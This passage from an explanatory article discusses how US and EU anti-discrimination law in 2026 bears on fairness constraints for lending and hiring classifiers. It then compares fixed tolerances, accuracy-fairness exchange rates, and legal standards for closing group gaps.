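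Lending law has changed in the same direction. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns creditors that liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A bank can therefore still face a federal disparate-impact claim over its mortgage model, though the new rule would bar such a claim over its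 car loans.

Some states have gone the other way. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and a lenders' association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's complaint that the rule makes home lenders prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The federal opinion on employment puts that burden on the person who complains. With a thousand test cases and a standard error of about 3 points on the gap, many comparisons between classifiers will be inconclusive, so the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

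Setting separate thresholds by race or sex is legally riskier than leaving a large gap. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden using different cutoff scores or adjusting scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. The ban on adjusting scores would cover ranking people within their own group. In lending, the New Jersey plaintiffs argue that federal law bars creditors from considering race at all. The Commission withdrew its 1979 affirmative action guidelines, effective July 6, 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that relying on them in good faith no longer protects an employer against discrimination claims.

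The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, treating even neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, that would cover training a classifier under a parity constraint even if it doesn't use group membership to make decisions, and perhaps also lowering the threshold for everyone to pass the four-fifths rule. This position is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case, where an employer can be liable for refusing an alternative with less impact. Courts will have to settle how far an employer may act on the gaps it measures.

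The European Union has no four-fifths rule. Its Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services as well as employment, forbids neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Courts therefore decide case by case how large a gap is permitted. EU law can also limit the use of group-specific thresholds. In the *Kalanke* case of 1995, the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented.

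### Tolerance, exchange rate or law

A fixed tolerance, such as 5 points, is easy to explain and audit. It gives everyone who retrains the model the same target, and nobody has to decide how much accuracy a gain in fairness is worth. But the number is usually arbitrary, and judging by Taufiq and colleagues' curves, the same tolerance can reduce accuracy very little on one data set and a lot on another. It also gives the lender no reason to bring the gap below 5 points, even when doing so would barely reduce accuracy.

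A lender can avoid that waste by setting an exchange rate, the penalty weight λ, which is how much extra error it will accept for each point of the gap it closes. At 0.02 points of error per point of gap, the lender in the evenly spread example would stop at a gap of 8 points, having added 0.045 points of error. A bank that uses one rate for all its models will close gaps where doing so adds the least error.

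The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to justify the rate, and the people who gain from a smaller gap may not be the ones who suffer from the errors. It can also give all-or-nothing answers. For a lender that can foresee every default, with two groups of equal size, closing each point of the gap adds half a point of error, so the lender would close the gap completely at any rate above 0.5 and leave it untouched at any rate below that. Biased labels also distort the rate. In the example with mislabeled repayers, closing the gap reduces true errors, so even a lender that puts no value on parity should want to close it.

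Leaving the choice to legislators and courts gives it legitimacy, because they answer to the public in a way that a lender's data scientists don't, and competitors face the same rules. But US law currently differs across loans and states, and several of the rules are being litigated. Even where disparate-impact law applies, passing a four-fifths screen doesn't establish that a classifier is lawful, and many points on the frontier would pass it.

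In practice, the lender should still consider the law first, because it determines which frontier the lender can use. If the lender has to apply one threshold to everyone in the evenly spread example, an exchange rate of 0.02 narrows the gap only from 12.5 to 12.4 points, and the classifier still fails the four-fifths rule. Meeting the rule would add an average of 0.25 points of error for each point of the gap closed, more than twelve times the rate the lender chose.
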